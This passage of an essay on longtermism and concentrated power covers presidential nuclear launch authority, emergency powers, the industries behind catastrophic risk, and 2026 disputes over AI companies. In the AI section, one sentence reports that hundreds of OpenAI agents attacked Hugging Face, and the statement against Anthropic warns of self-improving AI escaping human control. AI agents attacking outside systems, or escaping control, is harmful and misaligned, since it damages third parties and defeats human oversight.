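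Others have begun to work on parts of this agenda. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that liberals should give particular weight to how freedom will be distributed in the long term. The agenda became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, published in August 2025. In another chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden answer no for standard population models. If they are right, longtermists have more reason to care about how people will be governed, not just whether they will survive.

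Curran (2025) challenges the second step of the argument from high stakes. She finds that longtermism conflicts with scepticism about aggregation, the view that many small harms to different people don't always add up to something worse than one large harm. On this view, the number of future people does not by itself make the stakes enormous, so it cannot by itself justify overriding the people alive now.

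The forum essay *Longtermism*, a response to the collection, argues that public debate could hardly handle arguments as intricate as those in the collection, if the case for protecting future generations needed them. Its author thinks people can support longtermism without such arguments. That may be enough to win votes for pandemic preparedness, but participants in a Long Reflection would have to choose between rival futures, and they would need the difficult arguments to do so.

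## Nuclear weapons and the growth of executive power

Ord and MacAskill leave open who would hold power while humanity protected itself. The atomic bomb provides the best historical evidence on that question, because it led governments to organise themselves around a danger to everyone. Cremer and Kemp argue that this made the American state less open and less democratic, and not necessarily safer. Anyone who proposes new powers against future dangers needs to take this history into account.

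### How a president orders a launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the procedure. If satellites detect missiles heading for the United States, officers alert senior commanders, who bring the president into an emergency conference. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense to use in a hurry, so planners simplified them into a list that a later aide compared to a breakfast menu.

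The president picks an attack option and proves his identity with a code printed on a card. Officers at the Pentagon can then send out the launch order, a message of about 150 characters, within a minute. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after their crews receive the order, and submarines can fire after about 15. Nobody can recall the missiles once they launch. The Congressional Research Service notes that missiles from Russia would arrive in around 30 minutes, and submarine-launched ones perhaps in half that time. Some analysts therefore estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

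Junior officers have little chance to object. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and only two crews need to turn their keys, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. The crews would not know why the president had given the order. Any effective refusal would have to come from the senior officers who receive the order first. They must disobey an illegal order, such as one for a strike that would kill civilians out of all proportion to its military purpose. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command that runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle he could not imagine these officers simply complying with such an order.

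The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about a launch order's legality to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than to a refusal. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, worries more about a president who becomes erratic during a war, when a strike is easier to justify, than about one who goes mad on an ordinary day. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, 70 million people would be dead. In 1974 Nixon's defence secretary was so alarmed by the president's behaviour that he told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state first, though they had no legal duty to do so.

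### From restraint to speed

Cremer and Kemp write that the nuclear stockpile and the threat of sudden war justified giving this power to one person. Later governments defended the arrangement on those grounds, but those were not the original reasons for it.

Harry Truman played little part in ordering the attack on Hiroshima. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the order, and the general in charge of the bomb project later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". Truman took control only after Nagasaki. On 10 August 1945 the chief of staff wrote that the next bomb must not fall on Japan without the president's express authority, and Truman told his cabinet that he disliked killing "all those kids". In 1948, when defence officials wanted the military to hold the bombs, he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.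 That September, the year before the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, the National Security Council adopted the rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

Once missiles could cross an ocean in half an hour, officials justified the president's existing power over nuclear weapons by the need to retaliate quickly. John F. Kennedy admitted in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the president's, and said, "History had given him this power." A theory of the state should be able to explain why a power outlasts its original purpose. This may be partly because each president inherits the power and has little to gain from giving it up. Truman and his successors would not even give Britain, their closest ally, a firm promise to consult it before using the bomb.

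The arrangement is partly defensible. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that sole authority and other reforms were meant to guard against rogue commanders and accidents. The danger was real, because for much of the Cold War some commanders had advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The last formal permission of this kind seems to have ended only in 1992. *A Sobering Duty*, a study by the Washington think-tank CSIS, also found that most presidents were horrified by the plans for total nuclear war and tried to avoid using the weapons, though that reassurance rests on the conduct of only 14 people.

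Civilian control requires that nobody can launch nuclear weapons without the president, but it doesn't require letting the president launch them alone. Only the need for speed justifies that, and it applies when enemy missiles are already in the air. Sole authority is therefore hardest to justify when a president wants to use nuclear weapons first.

### Scarry's constitutional argument

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the arrangement violates the American constitution, which she says contains two checks on war. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, which makes legislators debate the reasons for it. In her reading, the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, spreads military force across the population, so leaders cannot wage war unless large numbers of citizens agree to fight. A president who wanted to kill millions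 of people with rifles would have to persuade a great many soldiers, but a handful of people can do it with nuclear weapons before Congress has time to meet.

Scarry also thinks nuclear weapons break the social contract, because people accept a government to be safer from violence. She therefore wants to abolish them, not just improve the launch procedure.

Her argument from the Second Amendment is much weaker than her argument from Article I. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the amendment protects an individual's right to keep a gun for self-defence, which has little to do with consenting to a war. The Article I argument applies mainly to first use, because the constitution's drafters changed Congress's power from "make" war to "declare" war partly so that presidents could repel sudden attacks, and retaliation against incoming missiles fits that exception. Congress has also paid for the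 weapons for some eighty years, though that is not the same as agreeing to a particular war.

### Launch authority in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Senator Markey and Representative Lieu, both Democrats, reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. They stressed that a president does not have to inform the defence secretary before ordering a launch (Markey and Lieu 2025, *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lieu Statement on President Trump Assuming Control*). Another bill, from Representative Scott Peters, would make the defence secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal.

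Knight-Boyle sees problems with both. The first would be hard to apply once a war had begun, and presidents often fight without Congress's approval. The second would in practice give an unelected official a veto over an elected president. Lawyers could also argue about when an attack is close enough for a strike to count as retaliation. These are reasons to draft carefully, but the objection about unelected officials does not apply to a vote in Congress. Although 61 per cent of Americans told pollsters that sole authority made them uncomfortable, the first bill made little progress. The latest House action that wtfvote.us lists in *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to two committees.

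War with Iran then made the question urgent. Donald Trump ordered an attack in February 2026 without Congress's approval (Mascaro, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran without approval*, 2026). In June the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, to pull American troops out. The resolution lacked the force of law, and the war went on (The Steady State and Curlee, *Hold Fast*, 2026). In November the broadcaster Tucker Carlson warned that Trump might consider a nuclear strike, though his warning is not evidence that anyone had planned one. Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026) reported that people across the political spectrum called on Trump to rule one out. Later that month the Senate again refused to limit attacks on Iran, despite Republican frustration with the war (CBS News,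 *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, 2026).

This is the wartime situation that worried Weaver. It also complicates Scarry's account, which connects the bomb to the fact that Congress has not declared war since 1942, before the bomb existed. But Trump bypassed Congress when he used conventional weapons, so the decline of Congress's war power must have other causes too.

### Secrecy

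The bomb also changed what citizens were allowed to know. Franklin Roosevelt's government hid the Manhattan Project even from Truman while he was vice-president. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime practice into a peacetime system. Officials normally have to decide to classify a document, but under the Act, information about how to design atomic weapons or make their fuel was secret from the moment it existed, unless the government released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and in principle the rule could cover a private physicist's notebook. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

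Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It failed against the main rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies had already passed on details of the design. But a poorer state or a terrorist group might still benefit from a working design, and Bostrom's argument about easily made weapons implies that some technical secrets are worth keeping.

Secrecy about policy is much harder to defend. The president's guidance on using nuclear weapons is classified, and the law requires the Pentagon to give Congress only an unclassified description of it. In *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Klippenstein (2026) published testimony in which a senior Pentagon official said that the department was "increasing" the president's nuclear options. Senators had received a briefing in a closed hearing that month. Such secrecy gives officials power over the agenda,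 because people cannot object to plans they don't know about.

### Restraint from outside, and the limits of one case

Public movements did restrain nuclear states. Around 1960, campaigners drew attention to radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear arsenals. Five years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

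Historians disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve, since Soviet reforms and the leaders' own fears also mattered. The gains are not secure, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. These movements and treaties limited tests and arsenals, but they did not change the president's authority to launch.

The French president can also order a nuclear launch, but in Pakistan a committee of civilian and military leaders formally decides. A nuclear state evidently does not have to give the decision to one person, though nobody knows whether a committee would keep control in a crisis.

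Future dangers may also differ from nuclear weapons. Governments built those weapons themselves, kept them out of private hands and had to prepare for an attack that would arrive within minutes. A pandemic spreads over weeks and the climate changes over decades, so officials would have a weaker excuse for bypassing a legislature. The American record shows that a democracy can give one person the power to destroy much of the world and keep that arrangement for generations. Researchers need to compare many countries and more ordinary emergencies to learn how often governments respond to danger by concentrating power.

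### The stomp reflex

Kemp uses the term "stomp reflex" for governments' habit of meeting a crisis by tightening control. One example he and Cremer give is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It expanded surveillance and allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Emergency powers are supposed to suspend normal rules briefly to preserve them. Cremer and Kemp fear that the suspension will become permanent, as it did in Germany when the Nazis took power. They also think people will accept harsher measures against more frightening threats, of which extinction is the most frightening.

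Cremer and Kemp cite a cross-country study as evidence that emergency powers can also make disasters deadlier. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) compared national constitutions, about nine in ten of which contain emergency provisions, with deaths from natural disasters. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, even after controlling for the disaster's severity. The finding concerns the powers that constitutions offered, which a government may leave unused, although Cremer and Kemp describe it as being about the powers that governments used.

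Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, but they proposed this after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test. Countries with weak public services might both lose more lives and give their leaders stronger emergency powers. Controlling for the strength of an earthquake would not solve this problem, because the same earthquake kills more people in badly built houses. The study also found that presidential democracies save more lives in disasters than parliamentary ones, so it does not support a simple rule that strong executives lead to more deaths. Less surprisingly, it found that basic rights suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency.

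Cremer and Kemp add that emergency powers rest on a mistaken fear of public panic. Disaster researchers have long found that most survivors stay fairly calm and help one another. The American researchers Lee Clarke and Caron Chess used the term "elite panic" for overreactions by people in charge, including their fear that everyone else will panic. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, exaggerated reports of violence spread through New Orleans. The mayor moved police from rescue work to stopping looters, and officers shot unarmed people on a bridge, killing two. Such cases don't show whether elite panic does more harm overall than public panic, but frightened officials can act with powers that residents lack, such as command of the police.

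### Emergency rule during Covid-19

In *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, Kemp (2021) used two trackers of civil liberties to report that 32 countries had enforced pandemic rules with the military, in some cases with casualties. According to Cremer and Kemp, governments used states of emergency more in 2020 than ever before.

These counts do not show whether the measures were justified or how long they lasted. New Zealand declared a national emergency in March 2020, closed its border and confined most people to their homes. It had no more deaths than usual over the next two years, though its isolation made the virus easier to keep out. The government ended the emergency after seven weeks. Britain let most of the temporary powers in its main pandemic law lapse after two years. But as Hungary's pandemic emergency neared its end in May 2022, its government changed the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring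 country could justify another emergency, and declared one at once.

Early in the pandemic, the legal scholar Alan Greene argued in *Derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that European states should declare emergencies openly and give formal notice that they were departing from the convention. He feared that exceptional powers would otherwise come to seem normal. WFD, a British body that supports democracy abroad, was more concerned that governments were using their powers with little or no parliamentary oversight, whether or not they had declared an emergency. Hungary shows why a declaration alone is not enough. Its governing party held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, so it could both renew the emergency and rewrite the rules for declaring one.

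## Which industries, militaries and governments produce catastrophic risk

The stomp reflex concerns what governments do once a danger has arrived. Luke Kemp has also asked who creates the dangers, and in a 2021 article for BBC Future he argued that catastrophic risk comes mainly from a few powerful bodies, which he calls "agents of doom". CSER, the Cambridge centre where he worked, quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power." In a later interview, in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blamed the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, rather than humanity as a whole or human nature.

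If Kemp is right that a few secretive industries, militaries and governments produce most catastrophic risk, a field that ignores them has missed the main cause of what it studies. But the producers could be few without being secretive, and even if they are both, that wouldn't show that restraining them would make anyone safer.

### Nuclear weapons and their contractors

Kemp's description fits nuclear weapons best. Nine states have them, and the United States and Russia own nearly 90 per cent of the warheads. In the United States, one person can order a launch. There are also few contractors. Northrop Grumman is building America's next land-based missile and its next bomber, Lockheed Martin makes the submarine-launched missiles, and General Dynamics builds the submarines. Northrop Grumman was the only bidder for the land-based missile after Boeing withdrew, so the air force had no rival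 offer when the programme's estimated cost rose by 81 per cent.

Companies build nuclear weapons only because governments order them. They lobby for contracts, and senators from states with missile bases defend the missiles partly for the jobs, but the president and Congress decide what to buy. "Military-industrial complex" covers both the buyer and the seller, so a campaigner can't tell from the phrase which of them to pressure.

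### Who is responsible for a tonne of carbon dioxide

The best figures on fossil fuel emissions come from Carbon Majors, a database run by the British think tank InfluenceMap. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, 32 companies were behind half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2024, down from 36 in 2023. Twenty-two producers account for a third of fossil carbon dioxide emitted since the Industrial Revolution.

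States owned 16 of the 20 fossil fuel producers with the highest emissions in 2024, including the top five: Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom. Those five accounted for 18 per cent of emissions, while the five largest investor-owned companies, including ExxonMobil and Shell, accounted for 5.5 per cent. *32 fossil fuel companies responsible for half of global co2 emissions* reports that state-controlled companies together accounted for 57 per cent. Countries that opposed a plan to phase out fossil fuels at the 2025 UN climate summit controlled 17 of the top 20. These figures support Kemp's point about concentrated power, but a critic who blames only private corporations overlooks most of that power.

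The figures also depend on how researchers count emissions. InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* starts from how much fuel each company produces, then adds the emissions from the company's own operations to the far larger emissions released when customers burn the fuel.

Suppose an Australian company mines coal, a Chinese steelworks burns it, and a family in France buys a car made from the steel. Carbon Majors assigns the carbon dioxide to the mining company. The national inventories that governments submit to the UN assign it to China, where the coal was burned. Consumption-based accounting assigns it to the French family. All three methods are correct, and they count the same emissions.

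Emissions are concentrated whether they are counted by fuel producer, by where they were released or by consumer, but the group responsible differs. Thirty-two companies produced the fuel behind half of the emissions in 2024. The United States, China and the European Union have released more than half of all the carbon dioxide emitted since industrialisation. The richest tenth of people account for roughly half of today's emissions through what they buy.

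The right method depends on the purpose. A court deciding whether a company deceived the public needs emissions counted by producer, while a government designing a tax on frequent flyers needs them counted by consumer. Kemp therefore has to justify blaming producers, and he can do so fairly well, because they usually know more about the harm than their customers do and have more power to change course. A commuter with no bus service, for example, can't do much about oil. This reason is weaker for some companies than for others. Coal India supplies much of the fuel for India's electricity, and India's emissions per person are less than half the world average, so the company's place among the top five is weak evidence of who benefits or who could have chosen otherwise.

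### The companies that train the most capable AI

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the strongest publicly available AI models, and a handful of Chinese companies are some months behind. Few others can afford the computing power. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale set a record for any company and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

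The group of most dangerous AI developers is small, but it changes much faster than the group of nuclear states. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a list drawn up in 2020 would have left it out.

### What the producers concealed

Concealment is easiest to document in the oil industry. From the late 1970s Exxon's scientists forecast global warming with good accuracy, but for decades the company publicly emphasised the science's uncertainty. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. Governments have hidden dangers as well. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

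Existential-risk researchers who rely on public records will underestimate a danger if the people who know most about it are withholding evidence. In 1980, a count of known laboratory accidents would have left out the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

The heads of AI companies fit the pattern less well, because they describe the dangers of their products in public. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, the computer scientist said that these companies admit to catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race. A company can still discuss extinction openly without disclosing its own recent failures. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported on an open letter that October whose signers, after several security incidents, wanted companies to make AI breaches public.

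### Lone attackers and the attack-chain model

Existential-risk researchers used to pay more attention to people with much less power than industries, militaries and governments. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that they had studied dangerous tools in detail but hardly asked who might use them. Torres imagined a world in which every citizen had a doomsday button and asked who would press it. Torres argued that states would not, because they want to survive, and that most terrorists would not, because they want to change the world, not end it. That left people such as apocalyptic believers and killers like the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999.

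That test explains why Torres's classification of dangerous agents contained no governments or companies. The test selects agents by motive, so it leaves out those that might cause a catastrophe without wanting one, including all of Kemp's agents of doom. Torres did recognise that far more people could cause a disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose.

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) compared weak and powerful actors directly. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so their paper is evidence against the claim that the field never considered power. They modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, such as designing a pathogen, producing it, testing it, avoiding arrest and spreading it. An attacker who fails at any step fails altogether. The chance of passing a step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power is very unevenly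 spread, with many weak actors and few strong ones.

If *n* actors each have a chance *p* of passing each of *N* independent steps, the expected number of successful attacks is *n* × *p*^*N*. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance at each step and ten strong actors each have a 0.7 chance.

| Steps in the attack | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, ten strong actors |
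|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.43 |

With six steps, the ten strong actors are more than 100 times as dangerous as the 10,000 weak ones. With three, the weak actors account for most of the successes. Making each step easier has a similar effect. If better tools raised the weak actors' chance of completing each step from 0.1 to 0.3, those actors would average 10,000 × 0.3^6, or about 7.3, successes even with six steps. Bostrom's home-made nuclear bomb is an attack with hardly any steps, so his worry about lone attackers and Kemp's about institutions can both be right, for different technologies.

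Sandberg and Nelson also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit attackers. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could therefore remain worthwhile even if every other step became easy, provided attackers could not get around it.

The invented example assumes that all ten strong actors try. Governments rarely want to start a plague that would kill their own citizens, and if fewer than about 1 in 100 of the strong actors tried, the weak ones would again be the more likely source. But a government can also cause a disaster by accident, as in the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk. A laboratory that leaks a pathogen doesn't have to avoid arrest or plan how to spread it.

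### Whether terrorists could destroy humanity

In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism specialists Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) judged it extremely unlikely that terrorists would cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation in the near to medium term. Several groups have wanted to cause a catastrophe of this kind but were far from able to. Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known example, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Later interviews with its members suggested that even they expected to survive an apocalypse and hold power in Japan afterwards.

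Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that a few of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want everyone dead. But an attack on that scale would be much easier for a group than for one person, and a group needs a shared ideology. They found few candidates, and Torres had already listed the main ones: apocalyptic sects, extreme environmentalists and people who would end all life to end all suffering. No violent group has openly adopted that last view.

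They thought biological weapons were the only existing weapons that might be within terrorists' reach, and making them takes less and less skill. In 2017 a fairly small Canadian company synthesised horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox. Some people in biosecurity now expect AI to spread such skills much further, and consider non-state attackers the largest source of biological danger.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe two less direct routes. A "spoiler" sabotages a protective measure, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. In "systemic harm", an attack leaves governments unable or unwilling to deal with larger dangers. Either might require only modest abilities but would end in catastrophe only in unusual circumstances. A terrorist could also try to provoke a war between nuclear powers or seize control of their weapons. Both of these attacks would use arsenals that governments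 had built, so reducing arsenals would reduce this kind of terrorism too.

### Whether curbing the few would reduce the risk

Knowing who produces a danger doesn't settle how to reduce it. Suppose an oil company cuts its output by 100 million barrels. The price rises, so its rivals produce another 60 million, and the world burns only 40 million fewer barrels. Economists call this effect leakage. Restraining one producer works much better if the others face the same limit or if customers can buy a substitute.

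Oil executives also defend themselves by pointing to demand. Darren Woods, the head of ExxonMobil, says his product will be in great demand for many decades, and the president of the American Petroleum Institute has announced a "Demand Decade". People do want fuel, but demand depends partly on public policy, and InfluenceMap's analysts say that large emitters lobby against the policies that would reduce it. A company that helps to block electric cars can't fairly treat the demand for petrol as something it has no influence over.

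Nuclear weapons are different because no competitor automatically replaces a warhead that Russia dismantles. Two governments could therefore make most of the cuts to the world's stockpile since 1986. An ally that loses nuclear protection might still build its own weapons, but that takes years and other governments can try to prevent it. Because a few governments hold most of the weapons, an agreement needs few signatures, though each of them is powerful enough to refuse.

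One of the 16 people Nathan and Hyams interviewed, the director of a non-governmental organisation, warned that rules in one country might encourage companies to move to another. Another, with long experience of the UN, complained that member states tend to undermine arrangements that include anyone else. Yet when pressed, the interviewees were reluctant to explain everything by power. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. If lack of time is often the reason for inaction, more staff and better advice might help where a campaign against powerful interests would not.

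Natural pandemics fit Kemp's account badly. No company or ministry produced the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people. One can still ask who runs crowded farms, where viruses can spread from animals to people, or who left hospitals short of supplies, but these questions concern exposure and vulnerability, and the answers involve a great many people. A senior epidemiologist told Nathan and Hyams that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding. This serious failure results from neglect by people with other priorities rather than from the actions of a secretive few.

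### The 2026 disputes over AI companies

The replacement problem matters most in AI, because the companies use it to justify their work. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave the field to others. Cremer and Kemp would call the assumption that powerful AI is coming anyway technological determinism.

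On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Within a week more than 1,000 people had signed, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the physicist Max Tegmark and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

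*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' more specific charges. They say Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company, and they don't try to show that it is more dangerous than its rivals. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and he thought Anthropic had avoided anything so severe partly by luck. If Benton is right, restraining Anthropic alone would mostly benefit OpenAI and Google. The signers could still be right that a reputation for safety helps a company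 recruit people who would otherwise refuse to join a race.

The dropped commitment illustrates both views. A company that pauses alone may lose its position to competitors, so a promise to pause is hardest to keep when it would matter. That explains why a company might withdraw the promise, but it doesn't help the employees and customers who had trusted it.

Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, had gone further a month earlier in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He asked researchers to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might push humanity "towards the brink". He accepted that staff have real reasons to stay, because they have far more information and resources than outsiders, and that chief executives face pressure from shareholders and competitors. But he rejected the claims that America must reach self-improving AI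 before China, and that each company must get there before the others because only it would use the technology morally. In his view, neither country and none of the companies is ready to build it safely.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given speeches to the Security Council that Bengio described as very similar to his own. He took their conduct to mean that they don't really believe they have a choice. A more charitable reading is that they sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to go first, as a government may be willing to disarm alongside its rivals but not alone. Bengio notes that the companies do ask for regulation. A good test of their sincerity is which binding rules they support when a legislature proposes some. The allegation about lobbying is therefore more damaging to Anthropic than its participation in the race.

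It is hard to know whether resignations would help. A company that loses its most cautious researchers may slow down, or it may replace them with less cautious ones. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton chose to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems, where he can use his knowledge without adding to the companies' capabilities.

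Bengio's letter was partly meant to recruit others to non-profit developers such as LawZero, which he founded in Montreal in 2025. The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026. It aims to build AI that obeys human safety instructions by design. Even if it succeeds, other companies can carry on as before unless they choose to adopt its methods or a government requires them to.

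## Whether capitalism raises long-term risk

If careless companies overtake careful ones, replacing the people in charge will not help much, because their successors will face the same competition. In *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh (2025) argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to oppose capitalism, the system behind that competition. Crary and Davidson had also complained that the field fails to criticize capitalism, but they wrote as opponents of longtermism. Venkatesh's argument relies on only a mild version of longtermism, that effects on distant generations matter to some degree when we compare economic systems.

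He defines capitalism as an economic structure in which private owners or their agents make most production decisions, under the incentives and constraints of market competition. In a command economy, officials make those decisions, and in some kinds of market socialism, workers' cooperatives do. Capitalism in this sense is a matter of degree. Even the United States has public schools and roads, and a country can become less capitalist without a revolution.

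### Effects that prices leave out

An externality is an effect on other people that market prices don't reflect. The owners of a coal-fired power station pay for coal and wages but not for the warming their emissions cause, so they burn more coal than they would if they had to pay for that too. Venkatesh argues that harm to people in the far future is nearly always an externality, because they can't pay today's companies to stop.

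The philosopher John Broome described how a market might still serve people who are not yet born. A forester choosing between oaks and redwoods that nobody will fell for centuries thinks about what the next owner will pay. The next owner thinks about the one after, and so on, until somebody sells the timber to those future people. Venkatesh replies that this chain can break, because a government may seize the forest, people may stop trading land, or civilisation may collapse. The forester must therefore be less sure that a market will connect her with people in ten thousand years than that those people will want cherry trees.

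Human survival is also a public good, which means nobody can exclude people who haven't paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Suppose a company owns a device that makes extinction less likely, and the lower risk is worth $100 to each of the eight billion people alive, or $800 billion in all. If the company has ten million shareholders, their part of the benefit is $1 billion. A company that serves only its shareholders won't spend more than that on the device. Everyone else could contribute, but each person does better by letting others pay.

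Governments have a similar problem. The United States has about 340 million people, so with the same invented figures, a government that cared only about its own citizens would count $34 billion of the benefit. That is much more than $1 billion but only about 4 per cent of the total. Abolishing private ownership would not remove this part of the problem, which comes from dividing the world into states.

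### How steeply investors discount the future

Venkatesh's other economic argument concerns discounting, the practice of giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Investors compare any project with what they could earn by lending the money. Long-term American government debt, among the safest investments, has returned an average of 1.7 per cent a year above inflation over 30 years. At that rate, $20 grows to about $108 in a century and about $419 million in a thousand years. An investor who discounts at 1.7 per cent will therefore prefer $20 today to $100 in a century or $400 million in a thousand years.

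A society that valued all generations equally would still discount future benefits a little, because it might not survive to enjoy them. The economist Nicholas Stern, in his review of climate change for the British government, put the chance of society not surviving at 0.1 per cent a year. Investors must also allow for events, such as a revolution, that would destroy their investments but leave people alive. Managers have even less reason to look far ahead, since their firm may fail or they may retire before a project pays off.

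The gap between 0.1 and 1.7 per cent overstates the disagreement, because Stern's figure applies to well-being and the market rate applies to money. Stern expected future people to be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so he discounted money at about 1.4 per cent. Over the life of a bridge, he and a bondholder would nearly agree. They would disagree more over much longer periods, especially if growth eventually stops and people no longer get richer. At 0.1 per cent, $54 in a thousand years is worth as much as $20 today. Most companies also demand much higher returns than government bonds pay, which strengthens Venkatesh's case.

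### Whether growth makes up for it

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks concern for the future is a reason to favour capitalism, because capitalism produces growth and growth compounds. He calculates that if the American economy had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans would have ended up no richer than Mexicans.

Venkatesh doubts that anyone can say how much of modern growth capitalism caused, since science, colonisation, fossil fuels and the potato spread in the same centuries. He accepts that the contrast between North and South Korea is some evidence that capitalism helps growth. But he adds that the system that was good for growth in the past may not be the best one in future, and that growth has also brought factory farming and weapons of mass destruction. Growth also cannot compound for ever. MacAskill calculated that if the economy grew by 2 per cent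 a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

That limit matters most to a longtermist. If growth has to level off, faster growth only means reaching the plateau sooner. In a future that would last 100,000 years, reaching it a century early would add at most 100 years of prosperity, whereas an extra percentage point of extinction risk would remove an expected 1,000 years. Cowen could reply that growth lowers the risk, and some economists do argue that richer societies spend more on safety. Whether growth lowers the risk is still unsettled, so it is not yet a good argument for or against Venkatesh.

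### From less capitalism to replacing it

The weaker of Venkatesh's two conclusions is that long-term welfare gives us reason to make the economy less capitalist, for example by taxing emissions, regulating dangerous products or funding research that investors neglect. Economics textbooks also recommend such measures, usually as ways to make markets work better, so whether to call them "anticapitalism" is mostly a question of wording.

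The strong conclusion, which he holds less confidently, is that we have reason to replace capitalism with a system in which it no longer predominates. Externalities and discounting can't establish this alone, because a government might correct both and leave most companies in private hands. He therefore adds several claims about power:

- Capitalism creates a class of owners with far more political influence than other people. They can lobby, buy newspapers or threaten to stop investing.
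- Owners tend to want less tax and regulation than voters do.
- Workers won laws against child labour partly by striking and voting, but future people can do neither.
- Well-meaning owners can't solve the problem, because competitors or shareholders will replace them if they give up profits.
- A more democratic economy would do better.

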